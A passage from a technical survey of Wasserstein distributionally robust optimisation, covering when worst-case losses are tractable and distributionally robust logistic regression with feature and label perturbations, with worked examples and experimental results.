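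Choosing p = 1 does not avoid this. The square root of the same loss is also convex but grows only linearly, and its worst case is the average loss plus ε times its Lipschitz constant, as explained later in this section. In the ℓ∞ norm, that constant is the square root of the maximum cut, so computing it is just as hard. In the 2019 tutorial, Kuhn and colleagues give a related proof for a linear function plus the Euclidean length of a transformed vector. They show that computing its Lipschitz constant amounts to maximising the ℓ1 norm over an ellipsoid, which is NP-hard.

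Restricting the support can make the worst case hard to compute even when the loss is concave. Suppose the feature vector z is binary and the loss is −(w·z − s)², where w is a list of whole numbers and s is a target. Maximising this loss over the whole unit cube is an easy convex program. Over binary vectors, however, the maximum is zero exactly when some of the numbers in w add up to s, and deciding whether any do is NP-hard. With p = ∞, the ℓ∞ norm, ε = 1 and a single training point at the origin, the adversary can reach every binary vector, so computing the worst case means solving this problem.

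These proofs use losses that would not appear in linear regression, but they rule out a general-purpose algorithm that is both exact and fast, unless P = NP. Tractability must come from the particular combination of loss, transport cost and support.

### Losses made of concave pieces

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn consider losses of the form ℓ(z) = max over k of ℓₖ(z), where each of the K pieces is concave and the possible points form a convex set. The absolute loss, for example, is the maximum of two linear functions. The search then splits into K searches, one for each piece, and the adversary takes the largest result. Each piece minus a convex transport cost is concave, so any local maximum in that piece's search is a global one.

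That makes it easy to find the worst case for a fixed model. Training also requires minimising over β and λ, and a solver cannot directly handle a minimisation with N × K maximisations inside it. The remedy is to turn each maximisation into a minimisation by applying duality again. For p = 1, the transport price can be written with the dual norm as

λ‖z − zᵢ‖ = max { u·(z − zᵢ) : ‖u‖∗ ≤ λ }.

Subtracting this maximum is the same as adding a minimum over u. Since the expression is concave in z and linear in u, and u ranges over a bounded set, we can swap the order of the two operations. The inner maximisation for piece k becomes

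min over ‖u‖∗ ≤ λ of { u·zᵢ + sup over z of [ ℓₖ(z) − u·z ] }.

The remaining supremum is a conjugate, which has a standard formula for most common functions. All the minimisations can now merge with the outer one, giving a single finite convex program with a vector u for each combination of training point and piece. This program is linear if the pieces are linear, the support is a polytope (a region with flat sides) and the norm is ℓ1 or ℓ∞. The program's size does not depend on ε.

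The pieces may even be discontinuous. Suppose the three training points are again 1, 2 and 6, and an alarm goes off when z ≥ 7. The loss is 1 if the alarm goes off and 0 otherwise. It is the maximum of two concave pieces, one that is zero everywhere and one that is 1 in the alarm region and −∞ outside it. For p = 1, moving probability from 6 to 7 uses 1 unit of budget per unit of probability, and moving it from 2 to 7 uses 5. With ε = 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 from the point at 6, so the worst-case alarm probability is 0.1. With ε = 1, it moves the entire 1/3 at 6, which leaves a budget of 2/3, enough to move another 2/15 from the point at 2. The worst-case alarm probability is then about 0.47.

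Finitely many concave pieces can approximate any continuous loss on a closed, bounded region as closely as desired, so the 2019 tutorial by Kuhn and colleagues calls the concave-pieces assumption unrestrictive. But the number of pieces can be very large. A loss that is a sum over T periods, with K pieces in each, takes Kᵀ pieces to write as one maximum, which is over a billion for two pieces and 30 periods. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn avoid this exponential growth when the transport cost is also a sum over periods. Each search then separates by period, and the program's size grows in proportion to N × K × T. However, they still obtain a linear program of exponential size for some planning problems in which a second decision follows the random outcome.

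If the pieces are not concave, the same program still gives an upper bound on the worst case, because swapping the maximum and the minimum can raise the value but cannot lower it.

Training can be hard even when the worst case for a fixed model is easy to compute. For instance, if the alarm threshold depends on the decision, the programs that Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn derive are no longer convex once the decision becomes a variable.

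### Convex losses and Lipschitz regularisation

The log loss is convex and smooth, so a finite number of concave pieces cannot reproduce it exactly. For p = 1, convexity helps in a different way when z can be any point in the space and the loss has Lipschitz constant L.

If λ ≥ L, moving never pays, because the loss rises by at most L per unit of distance and the transport costs λ. Each inner maximisation equals the loss at the training point. If λ < L, there are two points between which the loss rises faster than λ per unit of distance. A convex function that rises at some rate along a line keeps rising at least that fast further along it. The adversary can therefore go as far as it likes in that direction and earn an unlimited profit, whichever training point it starts from. The dual is infinite for every λ below L, so the best price is L itself, and

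worst-case loss = average training loss + εL.

Adding a multiple of the Lipschitz constant L to the average loss is called Lipschitz regularisation. For a linear model with the log loss or the absolute loss, L is the dual norm ‖β‖∗ if only the features can move. The upper bound ε‖β‖∗ from the first section is then exact, so the robust problem is ordinary fitting with that term as a penalty on the size of the coefficients.

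The formula is still an upper bound for every order p ≥ 1, every support and every loss with a Lipschitz constant, but it can be very loose. For the non-convex loss min(|z|, 1), with a single training point at 0 and ε = 5, the formula gives 5, although the loss never exceeds 1.

For the hinge-shaped loss max(0, z − 1) and one training point at 0, the worst case at p = 1 is ε, but no distribution attains it. The adversary can move probability 1/n to the point εn, which uses the whole budget and gives an expected loss of ε − 1/n once εn exceeds 1. As n grows, the expected loss approaches ε and the point moves further away. For ε = 1, the worst case is only ¼ with p = 2 and zero with p = ∞. The convenient formula at p = 1 thus depends on letting the adversary move tiny amounts of probability very far.

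Sometimes the penalty has no effect on the decision. Consider a newsvendor who pays h for each unsold newspaper and b for each missed sale. The steepest slope of the cost as a function of demand is the larger of h and b, however many papers the newsvendor orders. If demand can be any number, the order-1 worst case is the average cost plus a constant, so the robust order quantity equals the ordinary one for every ε. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest that this may explain why ordinary fitting does surprisingly well on such problems.

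### Quadratic losses and small radii

The max-cut example used a convex quadratic loss and an ℓ∞ norm. With the Euclidean norm and p = 2, the worst case for the same loss is easy to compute. Write the loss as z·Az + 2q·z, where A is a symmetric matrix. The inner objective is also quadratic, and its curvature comes from A − λI, where I is the identity matrix. If λ is below the largest eigenvalue of A, the objective curves upwards in some direction and its supremum is infinite. If λ is above it, the objective is concave and solving a linear system gives its single maximum, which leaves only the search over λ. Kuhn and colleagues write the problem as a semidefinite program, a convex program whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. This works even if the loss is neither convex nor concave.

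For the triangle, the largest eigenvalue of A is 0.75, so the maximum loss is 0.75 if the single training point at the origin can move a Euclidean distance of at most 1. A Euclidean ball of radius √3 contains the whole box from −1 to 1, so the maximum over that ball, 3 × 0.75 = 2.25, is a quick upper bound on the maximum over the box, which is 2. A modeller who can accept a Euclidean transport cost avoids the hard problem, but the adversary can then move the point within a ball instead of a box.

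For smooth losses in general, the worst case is easy to approximate when ε is small. Near a training point, the loss changes by about gᵢ·v when the point moves by v, where gᵢ is the gradient there. For p = 2, the highest value of gᵢ·v − λ‖v‖² is ‖gᵢ‖∗²/(4λ). Let G be the root mean square of the N values ‖gᵢ‖∗. The dual is then approximately the average loss plus λε² + G²/(4λ). The best price is λ = G/(2ε), which gives

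worst-case loss ≈ average training loss + εG.

Shafiee and colleagues give the general version and show that the error is of order ε². For p = 2, they also show that adding ε²/2 times the Lipschitz constant of the gradient makes the approximation an upper bound.

A small radius can also make the exact search easier, because it makes λ large. If the loss has a second derivative of at most M in every direction and the cost is the squared Euclidean distance, the inner objective is concave whenever λ ≥ M/2. Gradient ascent then finds the best move, even for a non-convex model. The approximation, however, depends only on the slope at the training points. In the hinge example that slope is zero, so the formula gives no increase in loss, whereas the true worst case at ε = 1 is ¼.

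### Linear predictors

For a linear model, the loss depends on the features only through β·x, so it has the form h(β·x) for some function h of one variable, which may depend on the label. If the label stays fixed, the adversary only cares about how far it shifts β·x. By the definition of the dual norm, a shift of t requires a move of length at least |t|/‖β‖∗, and some move achieves this length. The d-dimensional search therefore becomes

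sup over t of [ h(β·xᵢ + t) − λ(|t|/‖β‖∗)ᵖ ].

Only the norm calculation still depends on the number of features. We can solve a one-dimensional problem by dividing the line into sections or, for many losses, with a formula.

This explains why the max-cut argument does not apply to the squared loss of a linear model. Like the max-cut loss, (y − β·x)² is a convex quadratic in x, but it varies in only one direction. With p = ∞, the adversary can shift β·x by up to ε‖β‖∗ either way. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the two ends, so the adversary has only two shifts to compare. The max-cut loss varies in as many as d − 1 directions, and the number of corners of the box to compare grows exponentially with d.

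One-dimensional searches can also handle non-convex losses. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. To change the prediction for a correctly classified point, the adversary must move the point a distance of y β·x/‖β‖∗ to the decision boundary. The worst-case error rate then follows from the same kind of budget calculation as in the alarm example. Minimising this error rate over β is still a non-convex problem, because the error rate jumps as the boundary passes a training point.

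Shafiee and colleagues develop this approach for linear models in regression, classification, portfolio selection and several other areas. They find that gradient-descent-type algorithms can sometimes solve the robust problem efficiently even if the loss or the transport cost is non-convex, but not if both are.

### When the loss grows faster than the cost

All these methods need the dual to be finite for some λ, which holds if the loss is at most C(1 + ‖z‖ᵖ) for some constant C. If the loss eventually outgrows every multiple of the transport cost, the adversary can keep gaining by moving points further out, whatever the value of λ, and the worst case is infinite.

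For a training point at 0 and the loss z², the threshold is p = 2. At p = 1, the worst case is infinite, as the first section showed. At p = 2, the inner objective is z² − λz², which is unbounded for λ < 1 and has a maximum of zero for λ ≥ 1, so the worst-case loss is ε². At p = 3, the inner objective has a finite maximum for every positive λ, and the worst-case loss is again ε².

The infinite values remain even with more data. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use this same example, with a true distribution that always produces 0. Every training set then consists entirely of zeros, and the true expected loss is zero. The order-1 worst case is still infinite for every positive ε, so it does not approach zero as N grows and ε shrinks. A higher order p solves the problem here, but no finite p is high enough for an exponential loss.

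Another option is to limit how far points can move. If z must lie between −R and R and ε is at most R, the order-1 worst case is εR, because the adversary moves probability ε/R to an endpoint, where the loss is R². The worst case is now finite, but it is proportional to R, so raising R from 10 to 1,000 as a precaution makes it 100 times larger.

### What a bounded support changes

Limiting the support rules out impossible points, such as negative prices, but it can also invalidate the simple formulas.

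Take the loss max(0, z − 1) with a training point at 0 and p = 1. On the whole line, the worst case is ε. If z cannot exceed 2, the worst case for ε < 2 is only ε/2. This is because moving the point to z = 2 changes the penalised loss by 1 − 2λ, where λ is the penalty per unit distance, so no move increases it once λ reaches ½. The proof of the Lipschitz formula requires moving points arbitrarily far along a line, which the limit rules out. The formula still gives a valid upper bound, but it is twice the true value. The bound is tighter when the limit is further away. With a limit of 10, the worst case is 0.9ε for ε < 10.

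This loss has only two linear pieces, so the concave-pieces method still gives the exact answer for any convex support, with extra variables to account for the support constraints. For a smooth convex loss such as the log loss, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn see no simple exact formula for a general convex support. The modeller can accept the Lipschitz upper bound or approximate the loss with linear pieces.

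An easy problem can also become NP-hard when there are limits on where points can go. The max-cut loss is easy to handle with the Euclidean norm and p = 2 if points can go anywhere. But suppose there is a single training point at the origin, ε = √d, and each coordinate must stay between −1 and 1. Every corner of this box is at a Euclidean distance of √d from the origin, so the adversary can put all the probability on any corner, and its problem is max-cut again.

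For a linear predictor, the formula |t|/‖β‖∗ for the length of the shortest move fails once the features are restricted to a region, because the unrestricted shortest move may leave that region. If the region is convex, one can still find the shortest allowed move by solving a small convex program for each shift t, but this loses most of the formula's simplicity.

### Comparing the two kinds of set

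The table compares the work needed to find the worst case for a fixed model. For the whole training problem to be a convex program, the loss must also be convex in β, whichever kind of set is used.

| Ambiguity set and loss | Size of the adversary's problem | Cost of one evaluation | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared, any loss | N weights, or at most two scalars after duality | N losses and a search over the scalars | Positive radius; no condition on how the loss varies with z |
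| Wasserstein, general loss | Infinitely many distributions, or λ and N searches over z after duality | N searches for each λ tried, NP-hard in general | Loss grows no faster than the transport cost |
| Wasserstein, K concave pieces | A convex program with about N × K vectors | One call to a convex solver | Convex support and transport cost; K not too large |
| Wasserstein, convex loss, p = 1 | Nothing left to search, since λ equals the Lipschitz constant | N losses and one Lipschitz constant | No limits on z; a Lipschitz constant that is easy to compute |
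| Wasserstein, quadratic loss, p = 2 | λ alone | Eigenvalues of one matrix and a search over λ | Euclidean norm; no limits on z |
| Wasserstein, linear predictor | λ and N one-dimensional searches | N short searches for each λ tried, and one dual norm | Fixed labels; no limits on the features; loss grows no faster than the transport cost |

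## Logistic regression with uncertain features and labels

If the adversary can change only the features, the order-1 worst-case loss for logistic regression is the average log loss plus ε‖β‖∗. But labels can also be wrong, for example when a clerk enters the wrong diagnosis or two radiologists disagree about the same scan. *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) lets the adversary change labels as well as features and proves that training is still a finite convex program.

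### The price of a flipped label

They use the Wasserstein distance of order 1 with the transport cost

c((x, y), (x', y')) = ‖x − x'‖ + κ |y − y'| / 2.

Since labels are +1 or −1, the second term is 0 if the label stays the same and κ if it flips. The modeller can choose any norm for the features. (Some papers leave out the division by 2, so a flip costs 2κ in their notation.)

The label cost κ has the same units as the feature distance. With κ = 1, flipping a label counts as much as moving a point a distance of 1, so a modeller who multiplies all the features by 10 should also multiply κ and ε by 10. The ratio ε/κ is easier to interpret because it is the largest share of the labels that the adversary can flip. Each unit of flipped probability uses at least κ of the budget ε. If ε = 0.05 and the modeller suspects that 2% of the labels are wrong, κ should be at most 2.5.

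### When moving the features pays

Define the margin of a data point as m = y β·x. It is positive if the model classifies the point correctly, and the log loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The adversary wants to make the margin smaller. By the definition of the dual norm, moving the features a distance t lowers the margin by at most t‖β‖∗, and some direction achieves this. If the label stays the same, the inner maximisation is therefore

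sup over t ≥ 0 of [ log(1 + exp(−m + t‖β‖∗)) − λt ].

The Lipschitz argument from the previous section applies here. If λ ≥ ‖β‖∗, moving the point never increases the loss by more than the penalty for moving it, so the supremum is the loss at the current point.

Now suppose λ < ‖β‖∗. Since log(1 + eᵃ) is greater than a, the expression in brackets is greater than −m + t(‖β‖∗ − λ). This grows without limit as t increases, so the supremum is +∞.

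This is Lemma 1 of the 2015 paper, except that the printed statement has −∞ in the second case. That must be a misprint, because leaving the point where it is achieves the current loss, so the supremum cannot be lower. The proof in the appendix arrives at +∞. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) gives the correct sign in a version that covers every convex loss with a Lipschitz constant. The sign matters because the modeller minimises over λ, so a value of +∞ rules out every λ below ‖β‖∗. This produces the norm constraint in the final program.

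The published proof takes a different route. It writes the log loss as a maximum of infinitely many linear functions of the margin, one for each θ between 0 and 1:

log(1 + e^(−m)) = max over θ of [ −θm − θ log θ − (1 − θ) log(1 − θ) ].

The concave-pieces method from the previous section applies for each θ. The supremum over features is finite only if θ‖β‖∗ ≤ λ. The steepest function has θ = 1, so this condition holds for every θ if ‖β‖∗ ≤ λ.

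### The convex program

Flipping a label changes the margin from m to −m and the loss to log(1 + eᵐ). The argument about moving features applies equally to the flipped point, so once λ ≥ ‖β‖∗ it should stay put as well. This leaves just two options for each training point, keeping its label or flipping it. With a variable sᵢ for the better of the two, the robust training problem is

min over β, λ and s of λε + (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ

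subject to, for every i,

log(1 + exp(−yᵢ β·xᵢ)) ≤ sᵢ,

log(1 + exp(yᵢ β·xᵢ)) − λκ ≤ sᵢ,

and ‖β‖∗ ≤ λ.

The program has d + N + 1 variables and 2N + 1 constraints. It is convex because the log losses and the norm are convex in β and λ enters linearly. If the ℓ1 norm measures feature distance, the dual norm is ℓ∞, and the last constraint bounds each coefficient by λ in absolute value.

We can remove the sᵢ by using the identity log(1 + eᵐ) = m + log(1 + e^(−m)). Flipping a label raises the loss by exactly the margin, so the problem becomes

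min over β and λ of [ λε + (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, mᵢ − λκ) ] subject to ‖β‖∗ ≤ λ,

where mᵢ = yᵢ β·xᵢ. Li, Huang and So (2019), in *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, use this form as the starting point for a faster algorithm. They describe κ as the reliability of the label measurements.

### Three points worked through

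Suppose there is one feature and three training points: x = 2 with label +1, x = 0.5 with label +1, and x = 1 with label −1. For the model β = 1, the margins are 2, 0.5 and −1, and ‖β‖∗ = 1. The log losses are about 0.127, 0.474 and 1.313, which average about 0.638. Let ε = 0.1.

First take κ = 1. The constraint requires λ ≥ 1. Between λ = 1 and λ = 2, only the first point has a margin above λκ, so the objective is

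0.638 + 0.1λ + (2 − λ)/3.

The objective falls as λ increases to 2. Beyond that, the last term is zero and the objective rises, so the best λ is 2 and the worst-case loss is 0.838.

The adversary's side of the problem gives the same answer. These are the available moves:

| Move | Gain per unit of probability | Cost per unit of probability | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first label | 2 | 1 | 2 |
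| Flip the second label | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flip the third label | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Move the features of any point a long distance t | nearly t | t | close to 1 |

The adversary raises the expected loss most by flipping the first label. The budget lets it flip the label for 0.1 of the 1/3 probability at that point, which raises the expected loss by 0.2, from 0.638 to 0.838. The optimal λ, which is the multiplier on the budget constraint, equals the increase in expected loss per unit of transport cost.

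With κ = ∞, the adversary can move features but cannot flip labels. The best λ is 1 and the worst-case loss is 0.738. As with the hinge-shaped loss in the previous section, the adversary can approach this value but not reach it, by moving ever smaller amounts of probability ever further. For example, moving probability 0.001 from the third point a distance of 100 adds about 0.0997 to the expected loss.

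With κ = 1, flipping the first label for all of that point's probability uses a budget of 1/3. If ε is larger, the adversary uses the rest to move features, which raises the expected loss by 1 per unit of transport cost, and never flips the second label. For ε = 0.5, the worst-case loss is about 1.471. The same rule applies to any data set and any β. The adversary flips the labels with the largest margins first, stops when mᵢ/κ falls to ‖β‖∗, and uses any remaining budget to move features. The 2017 paper proves this result in general.

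For a correctly classified point, mᵢ/‖β‖∗ is the distance to the decision boundary, where β·x = 0. The adversary therefore does better by flipping the point's label than by moving its features exactly when the point is further than κ from the boundary.

### How the label cost changes the fitted model

So far β has been fixed at 1. Fitting it to the three points by ordinary logistic regression gives β ≈ 0.63. The robust fit with ε = 0.1 gives about 0.35 when κ = ∞ and about 0.11 when κ = 1, so allowing label flips at the same radius makes the predictions much less confident.

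For small radii, there is a simple formula for this effect. If ε is at most κ/N, the adversary cannot afford to flip all the probability at even one training point, and the robust objective is

average log loss + ε · max( ‖β‖∗, (largest margin)/κ ).

In the example, the largest margin is 2β, so the penalty is 0.2β instead of 0.1β. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that, for κ = ∞ and Euclidean distance, the worst case initially rises by ‖β‖₂ per unit of radius, where β is the ordinary logistic regression solution.

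The label term penalises confidence. The ordinary log loss always falls as a point's margin grows, so it rewards greater certainty even about points the model already classifies correctly. In the robust objective with λ fixed, a point's contribution falls until its margin reaches λκ and then rises. At λκ = 2, for example, the contribution starts to rise once the model assigns a probability of about 0.88 to the recorded label. The penalty is sensible if some labels are wrong, because the log loss on a mislabelled point is roughly equal to the margin it would have with the correct label.

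The model learns nothing when ε ≥ κ/2, because the adversary can then flip the label on half the probability mass at every training point, which removes all the information in the labels. Every β then has a worst-case loss of at least log 2 ≈ 0.693, and β = 0 attains this bound by always predicting a probability of one half. The coefficients can reach zero at much smaller ε. In the three-point example, this happens at ε = 0.125 with κ = 1 and at ε = 0.25 with κ = ∞.

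### The limit κ = ∞

As κ grows, flipping becomes too expensive, the second group of constraints drops out and the best λ falls to ‖β‖∗. What remains is the penalised problem from the previous section,

min over β of [ (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ β·xᵢ)) + ε‖β‖∗ ].

This is norm-regularised logistic regression, a standard way to reduce overfitting that long predates Wasserstein DRO. The regularisation coefficient is the radius of the ball, and the choice of feature distance determines the penalty. The ℓ∞ norm gives the ℓ1 penalty, which tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero, while the Euclidean norm penalises the Euclidean length of β.

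Many software packages penalise the squared Euclidean length instead, which does not correspond to a worst case of this form. The 2017 paper points out that the two penalties still produce the same set of fitted models as their coefficients vary.

In *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference And Applications to Machine Learning*, Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2016) make the cost of changing a label infinite from the start and prove (Theorem 2) that the robust problem then equals regularised logistic regression exactly. They call the 2015 result an approximate version of this, because it reaches the regularised problem only as a limit. Their proof needs a duality theorem that allows infinite transport costs.

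For any given training set, though, a finite κ is enough to make the two problems coincide. The margin mᵢ is at most ‖β‖∗‖xᵢ‖, which is at most λ‖xᵢ‖, so every term max(0, mᵢ − λκ) is zero if κ is at least as large as the biggest ‖xᵢ‖ in the training data. In the three-point example, κ = 2 gives the same fit as κ = ∞.

In the limit, the adversary cannot change any label, so every distribution in the ball has exactly the same proportion of positive labels as the training set. This is a strong assumption. If 30 of 100 patients in the sample have a disease but the true rate is 28%, the true distribution is infinitely far from the sample, so no ball of finite radius contains it. The simplest argument for an upper bound on the true loss therefore fails, although regularisation may still work well for other reasons.

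Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015) are right that κ = ∞ reflects a belief that label measurements are exact. Their claim that it also reflects a belief that the label is a deterministic function of the features is too strong, because the adversary can still move a positive point onto a negative one. In the example, it can use the budget of 0.1 to move probability 0.2 from the positive point at x = 0.5 to x = 1, where the negative point lies, without changing its label. The resulting distribution is in the ball and has both labels at x = 1. The 2017 paper claims only that, for classification, regularisation implicitly treats the recorded labels as exact.

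### Accuracy and tail loss

The 2015 paper compared ordinary logistic regression, regularised logistic regression (κ = ∞) and the robust model with κ = 1. It used three data sets from the public UCI machine-learning repository and three pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST image collection. Results are averages over 100 random trials. For the UCI data, each trial trained on 60% of the points and tested on the rest. For MNIST, each trial trained on 1,000 random images and tested on the complete test set. The feature distance was the ℓ1 norm.

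The percentages of correct classifications, with their standard deviations across trials, were as follows.

| Data set | Robust, κ = 1 | Regularised | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 87.0 ± 2.6 | 86.1 ± 3.1 | 84.8 ± 4.3 |
| Thoracic Surgery | 83.8 ± 2.0 | 83.1 ± 2.0 | 82.7 ± 2.0 |
| Breast Cancer | 95.8 ± 1.2 | 95.5 ± 1.2 | 94.4 ± 1.8 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 98.6 ± 0.2 | 98.0 ± 0.3 | 97.8 ± 0.6 |
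| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 93.7 ± 1.1 |
| MNIST, 5 or 6 | 96.7 ± 0.4 | 95.7 ± 0.5 | 94.9 ± 1.6 |

The robust model had the highest average accuracy every time, beating the regularised one by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. On the UCI data, these gains are much smaller than the variation between trials, so someone with a single Ionosphere training set could easily find that the regularised model does better. The averages are more precise. If the 100 trials were independent, the standard error of each average would be a tenth of the standard deviation between trials, and the gains would be a little over two standard errors on Ionosphere and Thoracic Surgery and a little under two on Breast Cancer. But the trials reuse the same few hundred points, so these figures overstate the evidence.

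The gains on MNIST are clearer. The error rate fell from 2.0% to 1.4% for distinguishing 1s from 7s, and from 4.3% to 3.3% for distinguishing 5s from 6s. These gains are at least as large as the standard deviations and many standard errors from zero.

The Thoracic Surgery dataset is a poor test of accuracy. About 85% of the patients survived the first year, so always predicting survival would have beaten all three models.

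The paper also reports the conditional value-at-risk of the log loss, which is the average loss over a fixed share of the test points, those with the highest losses. It does not state what share the table uses.

| Data set | Robust, κ = 1 | Regularised | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 3.5 ± 2.0 | 4.2 ± 1.5 | 10.5 ± 6.9 |
| Thoracic Surgery | 2.2 ± 0.2 | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 3.0 ± 1.9 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.9 ± 0.2 | 1.3 ± 0.4 | 20.3 ± 15.1 |
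| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 3.9 ± 2.8 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 1.45 ± 0.20 | 8.7 ± 6.5 |
| MNIST, 5 or 6 | 0.84 ± 0.08 | 1.35 ± 0.20 | 14.1 ± 9.5 |

The robust model reduced this tail loss by 4% to 43% compared with regularisation. The reductions were large relative to their spread on Breast Cancer and MNIST, but not on Ionosphere and Thoracic Surgery. Most of the improvement over ordinary logistic regression came from regularisation, which needs no label flips.

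A useless model can also have a low tail loss. The model β = 0 has a log loss of 0.69 on every point, so its tail loss is 0.69, which is lower than the robust model's on five of the six data sets. The tail results are meaningful only because accuracy rose too.

One of the paper's simulations has the same trade-off. It used 100 training points with 10 features, κ = 1 and Euclidean distance. Increasing the radius ε lowered the average of the worst losses but raised the average loss over all test points. For ε ≥ 0.1, the coefficients were approximately zero.

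The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which also published the referees' comments and the authors' reply in a file titled *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*. One referee called the accuracy essentially the same as that of the competing methods and suggested measuring tail loss. Another thought three data sets were too few. In response, the authors added the tail-loss results and the MNIST experiments. They also explained that they had set κ = 1 in advance for all experiments rather than tuning it, which makes the consistent ranking more impressive.

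It is less clear that the gains came from modelling label errors. According to the paper, its theoretical formula guided the choice of the radius ε, and on Ionosphere the robust model did better than the regularised one at all sufficiently small radii. But at the same radius, the robust model shrinks the coefficients more, as the three-point example showed, so a regularised model with a larger ε might have done as well. The paper did not test the label-error explanation directly by adding a known number of wrong labels. The regularised baseline is also unusual because, with an ℓ1 feature distance, it penalises the largest absolute coefficient, whereas most people penalise the sum of the absolute coefficients or the sum of their squares.

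On a modest-sized problem with 1,000 training points, the general-purpose solver IPOPT took 2.1 seconds for ordinary logistic regression, 4.2 seconds for the regularised problem and 9.2 seconds for the robust one. Specialised algorithms are much faster than IPOPT.

### Tuning the label cost

In 2017, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues made a fairer comparison, but used support vector machines instead of logistic regression. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), and the transport cost treats labels in the same way.

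In the first experiment, linear classifiers were trained on 500 MNIST images at a time with different values of κ. The best value was 0.25 at every radius, and accuracy dropped noticeably for values above or below it. With κ = 0.25, the best accuracy was slightly higher than with κ = ∞, and a considerably wider range of radii came close to it, which could make the radius ε easier to choose. However, this value of κ was found using more than 12,000 test images, which a modeller would not have.

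The second experiment used kernels, which let a linear method fit curved decision boundaries. Both κ and ε were chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the training data into five parts and tests on each part in turn. With a polynomial kernel, finite label costs raised accuracy from 95.2% to 97.0% on 3 versus 8, and from 95.0% to 96.5% on 4 versus 9. With a Gaussian kernel, the regularised classifier already reached 97.0% and 96.8%, and allowing label flips added only 0.2 and 0.1 points, less than the standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4. Tuning κ therefore adds little when the kernel is well chosen.

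The third experiment compared linear classifiers on ten UCI data sets with three feature norms each, again with cross-validation. Allowing a finite κ raised the ROC-AUC, measured from 0 to 100, in 24 of the 30 comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in five. The largest gain was 3.1 points, on Thoracic Surgery, where the standard deviation was about 6.5. The largest drop was 0.5. The paper describes the improvement as consistent across all the data sets, which slightly overstates the results, but they are reasonable evidence that a tuned label cost usually helps slightly and rarely does much harm.

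*Private and Distributionally Robust Federated Multiclass Classification* (2026) applies the same construction, an order-1 Wasserstein ball with a feature distance and a label penalty κ, to problems with more than two classes.

### Bounds on the misclassification probability

The log loss is convenient for training, but users often care more about how often the classifier is wrong. Once the model is trained, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compute the highest and lowest error rates of any distribution in the Wasserstein ball. Each requires a linear program, since β is now fixed. The highest error rate is

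min over λ, s, r and t of λε + (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ

subject to, for every i,

1 − rᵢ mᵢ ≤ sᵢ,

1 + tᵢ mᵢ − λκ ≤ sᵢ,

rᵢ‖β‖∗ ≤ λ, tᵢ‖β‖∗ ≤ λ, and rᵢ, tᵢ, sᵢ ≥ 0.

The first constraint covers points that keep their label, and the second covers points whose label the adversary flips. The auxiliary variables rᵢ and tᵢ come from applying duality to the search for the nearest point on the other side of the decision boundary.

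For a correctly classified point, the best rᵢ is λ/‖β‖∗ and the best tᵢ is zero. The constraints then require sᵢ to be at least 1 − λ min(dᵢ, κ), where dᵢ is the point's distance to the boundary. The adversary therefore turns the points with the smallest min(dᵢ, κ) into errors first, until the budget runs out. The lowest error rate is 1 minus the maximum accuracy, which a second linear program finds by turning errors into correct classifications within the same budget.

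In the three-point example with κ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the model misclassifies one point, so the training error rate is 1/3. The adversary uses the least budget to create an error by moving the second point to the boundary, 0.5 away. The budget is enough to move probability 0.2, which gives a maximum error rate of about 0.53. Correcting the third point uses 1 unit of budget per unit of probability, whether the adversary moves it or flips its label, so the minimum error rate is about 0.23. The worst distribution for the error rate differs from the worst for the log loss, for which the same adversary flipped the label of the first point, the one furthest from the boundary.

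If the ball contains the true distribution, the true error rate lies between the two bounds, even though β depends on the training data. The programs take 0.05 seconds to solve with 1,000 training points. But the interval can be wide. On Ionosphere, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.19 at a radius of about 0.05. The lower bound was uninformative, but the upper bound was fairly informative because the robust model's average test error was 0.13. The 2017 paper applied the same method to a support vector machine trained on 100 simulated points with 20 features, and got a 95% interval of 0.008 to 0.162 at a radius of about 0.009.

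## Logistic regression with categorical features and with perturbed test inputs

The program in the previous section lets the adversary move the features to any real values, so it needs only two cases for each training point, one where the label is kept and one where it is flipped. But many features are categories, such as blood type or day of the week, with no values in between. The program also assumes that nobody tampers with new data points before the model classifies them. Dropping either assumption changes the program.

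### Categories treated as numbers

Linear models usually handle a category with s possible values by one-hot encoding, which uses s − 1 features that are each 0 or 1, with at most one equal to 1. If the earlier program treats these features as ordinary numbers, the adversary can set them to values that match no category, such as 0.4, −3 or 1,000,000.

Selvi, Belbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Wasserstein Logistic Regression with Mixed Features*, give an example with a single feature z that is always −1 or 1. The labels follow a logistic model with β = 1. Switching z from −1 to 1 and flipping a label each have a transport cost of 1. With 250 training points and ε ≈ 0.032, their computed worst-case distribution assigns a probability of two in a million to z = 15,312. The exact value depends on the cutoff at which the computation stops, because no distribution attains the worst case here. A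 cutoff ten times smaller would put the point at about 158,000.

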